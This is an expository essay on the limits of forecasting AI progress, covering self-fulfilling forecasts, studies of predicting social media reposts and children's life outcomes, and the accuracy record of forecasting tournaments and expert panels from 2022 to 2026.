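Mathematicians call such an x a fixed point. One always exists if the outcome must stay within the same limits as the forecast and R is continuous, meaning a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

For example, suppose that a respected institute forecasts how many times the time horizon will double next year. If it forecasts no progress, nobody takes precautions and the horizon doubles four times. Each doubling in the forecast prompts precautions that cost a third of a doubling:

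R(x) = 4 − x/3

If the institute ignores the reaction and publishes 4, the horizon doubles only 2.67 times. If it publishes 3, people take enough precautions to bring the outcome down to exactly 3. The general proof uses the same idea. When the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be below 0, and when the forecast is 4, the outcome can't be above 4. If the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes, it must equal the forecast somewhere from 0 to 4.

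In this example, the institute could find the answer by trial and error. If people react the same way every year and the institute always publishes the previous year's result as its forecast, the forecasts run 4, 2.67, 3.11, 2.96 and so on, and each error is a third the size of the last. If each extra doubling in the forecast reduced progress by more than one doubling, the forecasts would swing further and further from the fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition for machine-learning models that developers keep retraining on data the models have influenced. The process settles down if the data do not respond too strongly to the models.

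### Where the assumptions fail

Many decisions about AI are all-or-nothing. Suppose a government will restrict training if the institute forecasts three or more doublings, and the horizon will double twice with the restriction and four times without it. No published number can then come true, even if the institute knows exactly how the government will react. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel's objection that the theorem rarely applies because people's reactions are rarely continuous. Large numbers of small investors might react smoothly enough for it to apply, but a few companies and governments probably would not.

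Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how much people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

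*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that forecasters don't need continuity if they choose their forecasts partly at random. In the government example, the institute could toss a coin and publish either 3 or a number just below it. The average outcome would be 3, matching the average forecast, but every forecast would be wrong by about one doubling. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts can pass every test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. His method also uses many repeated forecasts to learn how people react, but the first automated coder will arrive only once.

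Other reactions allow more than one correct forecast. Suppose companies invest heavily only if they expect fast progress, so that a forecast of two doublings leads to two and a forecast of four leads to four. The institute would be right either way, and its choice of forecast would determine how fast AI develops. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run. He finds that if everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct secret one is not. AI companies behave somewhat like trackers when they invest because their rivals are investing.

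Scoring forecasters for accuracy can make this worse. Suppose that the chance of an event is 30% plus half of whatever probability the forecaster publishes. The honest forecast is 60%, because 30% plus half of 60% is 60%, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. If the forecaster publishes 100%, the chance rises only to 80%, but the expected score improves to 0.20. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that forecasters can improve their score by making the outcome more predictable as well as by being more accurate.

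### Whether this is a third kind of limit

Some uncertainty about human choices is practical. Companies publish their spending plans, and the January figures for 2026 predicted the year's spending fairly well. Access to OpenAI's security reviews might also have made its pauses less surprising.

The case for an intrinsic limit rests partly on decisions that nobody has made yet, some of which will depend on accidents such as September's configuration error. In this respect they resemble unforeseeable discoveries. A more unusual reason is that a public forecast can change what it predicts. In the example of the government that reacts to a threshold, no public forecast can come true, even with perfect knowledge. The institute could still be right if it wrote down "four doublings" and kept it secret, so this limit applies only to public forecasts.

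Hawkins and Sutton give some support to the idea of a third kind of uncertainty. They say that climate science can reduce only the uncertainty from models and internal variability, not the uncertainty from emissions. But governments and companies can resolve much of the uncertainty about emissions through their own choices, and the same is true of AI. For an outsider who cannot affect a decision, uncertainty about it is a mixture of practical and intrinsic limits like any other. The people making the decision face a different kind of uncertainty, because they can reduce it by committing to a course of action. For example, a government could make its behaviour easier to predict by announcing in advance which measured capabilities would trigger restrictions. Publishing a forecast would not trigger them, because the rule would depend on measurements.

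## What past forecasting errors reveal

Without a trusted model of AI progress, forecasters cannot estimate an intrinsic limit as meteorologists do, so they have to look for clues in their past errors. Some patterns of error show that forecasters could have done better, but it is much harder to show that no better forecast was possible. Social scientists ran into this difficulty when they tried to measure how predictable social media posts and children's lives are.

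### Signs of a practical limit

Forecasters could probably have avoided much of their error if any of these is true:

- Most of the errors are in the same direction.
- Someone else did better with the same information.
- Better data or methods improved the forecasts.

To see why direction matters, suppose that one forecaster's dates for three events are 3, 4 and 5 years too late. Another's are 5 years too early, 1 year too late and 4 years too late. Their average squared errors are similar, at 16.7 and 14. Statisticians divide this kind of error into two parts:

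average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, and variance measures how far the individual errors scatter around it. The first forecaster has a bias of four years, which accounts for 16 of the 16.7, and could have removed it by moving every date four years earlier. The second has no bias, so no fixed adjustment would have helped. (The first forecaster can use the correction next time only if the bias stays the same.)

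The "someone else" in the second sign can be a simple rule. Wesselkamp and colleagues compare ecological forecasts with a benchmark, such as the long-term average for the time of year. They define the relative forecast limit as the lead time at which the forecast stops being more accurate than the benchmark. If a forecaster does worse than a benchmark that anyone could have calculated, at least part of the error came from practical limits.

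Forecasting errors that scatter in both directions and that nobody manages to reduce suggest an intrinsic limit, but they don't prove one, because the missing information may exist somewhere. For example, the numbers from a computer's random-number generator look random to everyone who lacks the starting value, but anyone who has it can predict them all. Repeated failures to reduce the errors therefore only make an intrinsic limit more likely. If one method succeeds, it proves that the earlier errors came from a practical limit.

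### Predicting which posts will spread

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to find out how much of a Twitter post's success is luck. They collected 852 million posts from February 2015 that linked to any of 100 popular English-language websites. They predicted how many times people would repost each post, using only information available before it appeared. They fitted their models to posts from the first three weeks and tested them on posts from the last.

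They measured success by

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the outcomes)

which is 0 for a forecaster who always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. Information about the content was nearly useless, with an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding how often people had reposted the user's earlier posts raised R² to 0.42, or 0.48 for the 183 million posts with complete information. That one fact did almost as well by itself as everything else combined.

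An earlier study by Bakshy and colleagues had reached an R² of only 0.34, so some of its error was practical rather than intrinsic. Its predictions for individual posts were poor but had almost no bias. On average, the predicted and actual numbers of reposts agreed closely, with an R² of about 0.98.

To estimate how much of the remaining error was luck, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users. A user who shared a post passed it to each neighbour with a fixed probability, which represented the post's appeal. They combined 10,000 starting users with 800 levels of appeal and simulated each combination 1,000 times, for 8 billion simulations in total. Runs with the same starting user and appeal differ only by luck, so the spread between them is the error that would remain for a forecaster who knew everything except luck.

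If every post had the same appeal, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could reach an R² of 0.93 when predicting how widely posts spread. If appeal varied by 15% from post to post, the maximum fell to 0.60, probably because a few very appealing posts can spread extremely widely or not at all. Imperfect knowledge also reduced accuracy. In one set of simulations, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in the forecaster's estimate of a post's appeal rose from 20% to 30%.

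Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are probably close to what their real forecasts achieved. Their 0.48 is four fifths of a ceiling of 0.60 but only about half of a ceiling of 0.93, so the conclusion depends on which simulation is more realistic. They also argue that if a better model could remove much of the error, extra information about users and content would probably have helped more than it did. This is suggestive, but the extra information may have left out whatever matters most. As in meteorology, the estimate of the ceiling comes from a model, and this one represents Twitter much more crudely than a weather model represents the atmosphere.

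### Predicting children's lives

Another approach is to give many researchers the same problem and see whether any of them can solve it. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) did this with data on 4,242 American families who had a child around 2000. The data contained 12,942 variables for each family, from the child's birth to age nine. Researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers gave them the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest to test the predictions.

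None of the 160 teams that took part predicted well. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did only slightly worse with four variables: the mother's race, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or of something closely related.

The teams used many different methods but made much the same mistakes. For every outcome, the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. The teams all did well on some of the same families and badly on the same few, so averaging their predictions hardly improved accuracy.

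These results make it unlikely that a better method would have solved the problem. But all the teams had the same data, so their shared failure cannot show whether other data would have helped. Salganik and colleagues claim only to have found practical limits in this setting.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for what the data had missed. They interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, choosing more than the usual share of children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. To avoid leading the families towards an explanation, the main interviewer did not know either figure. Grades ran from 1 to 4, and the interviews suggested three kinds of reason for the errors:

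- Something happened after the last measurement. Charles, whose predicted grade was 3.15, got 1.75. In the one term that counted, he took his online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.
- Nobody had asked about something important. Lola got 3.75 instead of 3.04. When her mother was in difficulty, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents had given her an address that let her attend a better one.
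- The survey had measured something too crudely. Hennessey got 1.25 instead of 2.71. At age nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available, but their relationship was far worse than that.

Lundberg and colleagues call all of this irreducible error, by which they mean differences between people who look identical in the data. The rest they call learning error:

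expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Learning error arises because researchers have too few cases to work out what usually happens to people with a given set of characteristics. Adding cases reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged, while adding variables reduces irreducible error but may increase learning error. A model with only 1,000 variables and the interactions between every pair has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the researchers had grades for only 2,121 children.

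AI forecasters have a more extreme version of this problem. They can list many possible causes of progress, such as chips, staff, algorithms, data and regulation, but they have only one history to learn from about how those causes combine. The teams in the family study could at least learn from what had happened to thousands of other children between the ages of nine and 15.

### Whether "irreducible" means intrinsic

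Only the first of the three reasons looks like an intrinsic limit. A better survey could have asked Lola about her neighbours and offered Hennessey a more negative answer option. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to the word "irreducible" for this reason. They argue that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to a set of information, and that lives hard to predict from today's surveys may become easy to predict from other data.

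Yan and Rahal divide the error in a prediction into four parts: measurement error in the inputs, measurement error in the outcome, error in the model, and true chance. People can in principle remove the first three. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know how much of today's error is due to chance, or how close today's forecasts are to the best possible accuracy, because nobody knows what data or methods researchers will have in future. They add that the amount of chance depends on the question. It is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when.

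Yan and Rahal are more hopeful than Lundberg and colleagues about new kinds of data, such as government records and essays that people wrote as children. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best of several machine-learning methods predicted how long individuals would live with an R² of only 0.013. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years, so it could barely distinguish people who died young from those who died old. But it used only basic social and demographic facts, so by their argument, its poor results are weak evidence about what medical records might achieve.

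Their argument is a good reason not to treat poor forecasts as proof of an intrinsic limit, but it is less helpful as a standard of proof. They say researchers can state how predictable an outcome is only after removing every other source of error. Nobody could confirm having done that, so by this standard meteorologists could not give a two-week limit for weather forecasts either.

It is more practical to test, as Pennekamp and colleagues do, whether the information already existed. No survey of Charles at age nine, however detailed, could have recorded that he would spend one term in the basement six years later. If no one could have predicted it from his circumstances then either, this part of the error was intrinsic at a lead time of six years. His family could easily have predicted it a week before the term began.

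Forecasters may also be unable to get information that already exists. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) cites an observation by Baan and colleagues that the source of an uncertainty is a separate question from whether people can reduce it. For example, an outsider's uncertainty about an AI company's unpublished results comes entirely from ignorance, but the outsider may have no legal way to see the results.

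### AI forecasts made in 2022

The best record of past AI forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

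Four of them concerned what AI would be able to do. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

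| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the first sign of a practical limit. The experts gave the actual results two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which is some evidence of the second sign. The two groups could discuss the questions and try to persuade each other, so the superforecasters had access to much of what the experts knew.

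The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the median superforecaster predicted 32 times the amount actually captured, and the median expert predicted 60 times that amount. A forecaster who saw the AI results and then expected faster progress everywhere would have made the climate forecasts worse.

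Over all 38 questions, individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The overall result is therefore only weak evidence that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

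### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In November and December 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives this as its main reason for saying that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

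A reader's comment on the post makes the result look less dramatic. The set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. An AI that solves 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15, and the chance that at least one AI does so is higher when several are tested. Luck is not the most likely explanation, but 15 problems are too few to rule it out.

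The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon is more informative. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the predicted increase had already happened with more than seven months left in the year.

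The experts probably used an outdated doubling time. Going from 1.5 hours in late April to their forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of December takes 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which was METR's older estimate. At the newer pace of about four months, the forecast would have been 6.4 hours. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, and one new model can be unusually good, but this looks like an error that published data could have corrected.

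Their longer-term forecast implied even slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, again at 80% success. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and doubles every seven months, it would reach eight hours after 1.2 doublings, in September 2027. The two forecasts are consistent only if progress slows sharply after 2026. This doesn't prove a mistake, because medians of different questions can disagree even if every expert is consistent. But forecasters can check for such inconsistencies without waiting years for the outcome, as critics of the AI 2027 model did when they found the fault in its formula.

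The AI Futures Project made the opposite error in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Forecasters who compared the story with later events found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later comparison gave about 75%. At those rates, an event set two years after publication would instead happen after 37 or 32 months. This error is much smaller than the tournament superforecasters' error, but it covers a shorter period. The comparisons may also understate the eventual error, because the story's fastest progress comes in its later stages.

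On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the expected dates for general AI also moved later during 2025 and 2026. But Sarma and colleagues report that, over a longer period, forecasts using Metaculus's definitions had gone from about 50 years away to about five. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 48 years earlier.

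Revisions to a forecast can reveal a bias before anyone knows the outcome. Forecasters who expect to be persuaded next year that AI will arrive sooner than they now predict should change their forecasts now. So if forecasters are using their information well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A series of revisions in the same direction suggests that they are reacting too slowly to the evidence.

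Forecast dates tend to move later as time passes without the event happening. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, say 10%, its median date is always 6.6 years away and moves a year later every year until it happens. The later dates on Metaculus may partly reflect this, so they are weak evidence that the earlier forecasts were too bold. The surveys' shift to earlier dates is stronger evidence of bias, because the passage of time would have moved the dates later.

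Forecasters who disagreed about when general AI will arrive seem to be converging. Those who expected it around the middle of the century have moved their dates earlier, while the *AI 2027* forecasts at first moved several years later. Both sides were responding to much the same evidence, so their original disagreement probably came partly from correctable errors. The convergence has not been steady, however. In early 2026, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his date earlier again by more than a year.

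### How much a short record can show

The tournament's four AI results look like overwhelming evidence of bias. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give all four together a chance of

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000. For the experts it would be one in 500. But the outcomes were not independent, because the same language models produced most of the progress on all four tests. If the tests all depended on a single development, the chance of all four results could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

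Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent questions. If n questions have a correlation of ρ with one another, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, four questions are worth 1.2. A thousand more tests over the same three years would raise this only to 1.25, because all of them would reflect the same period of AI progress. To learn much more, forecasters need results from other periods. Farmer and Lafond could test their method on 53 technologies and thousands of past forecasts, and AI forecasters have nothing comparable.

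The correlation also weakens the first sign of a practical limit, because errors in the same direction suggest a correctable mistake only if they come from separate surprises. Suppose an unpredictable discovery in 2023 raised scores on every test. All the forecasts from 2022 would then be too low and would look biased, even though no forecaster could have done better.

An unpredictable discovery would not explain why experts gave the actual results much more probability than superforecasters did, or why the 2026 panel's forecast of time horizons matched an outdated doubling time. In September 2025 the institute reported that forecasters had underestimated AI. Two months later it asked the question about programming problems, and experts underestimated AI again. Some of them may not have read the report, but a bias that continued after its publication is more likely to be a habit than bad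 luck.

All this evidence comes from forecasts made about three years ahead or less, mostly of test scores. It is little help in judging forecasts of general AI in 2035 or 2050, which no one can check yet. Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting, among other weaknesses, lacks resolved forecasts for calibration, which means comparing stated probabilities with how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives ten independent events a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen, but there is a 35% chance that none will and a 26% chance that two or more will. Ten results would therefore barely distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

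Good short-term forecasters may not be good at long-term forecasting. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views about the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100. So nobody can yet settle the disagreement about long-term risks by checking who did best on the short-term questions.

Forecasters can respond to such a thin record by spreading their probability over a wide range of dates, as the institute's panel does to some extent. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. The same expert gives a 25% chance that this agreement, if it happens, will come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%.

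A single date such as 2050 leaves out most of this. Suppose a research programme needs until 2039 to produce results and would be worthless once general AI arrives. These figures imply a one in five chance that general AI arrives first, so the programme keeps about 80% of its expected value. Someone who planned only for 2030 would never start it, while someone who planned only for 2050 would see no risk to it. The risk is large enough to justify some preparation for early dates.

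Widening a range does not correct a bias, though. If the panel is still underestimating progress, its whole range is too late, and widening it in both directions would add probability to dates after 2065 as well as to the next few years. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the century will rarely be badly surprised, but gives a planner little help in deciding what to do first.
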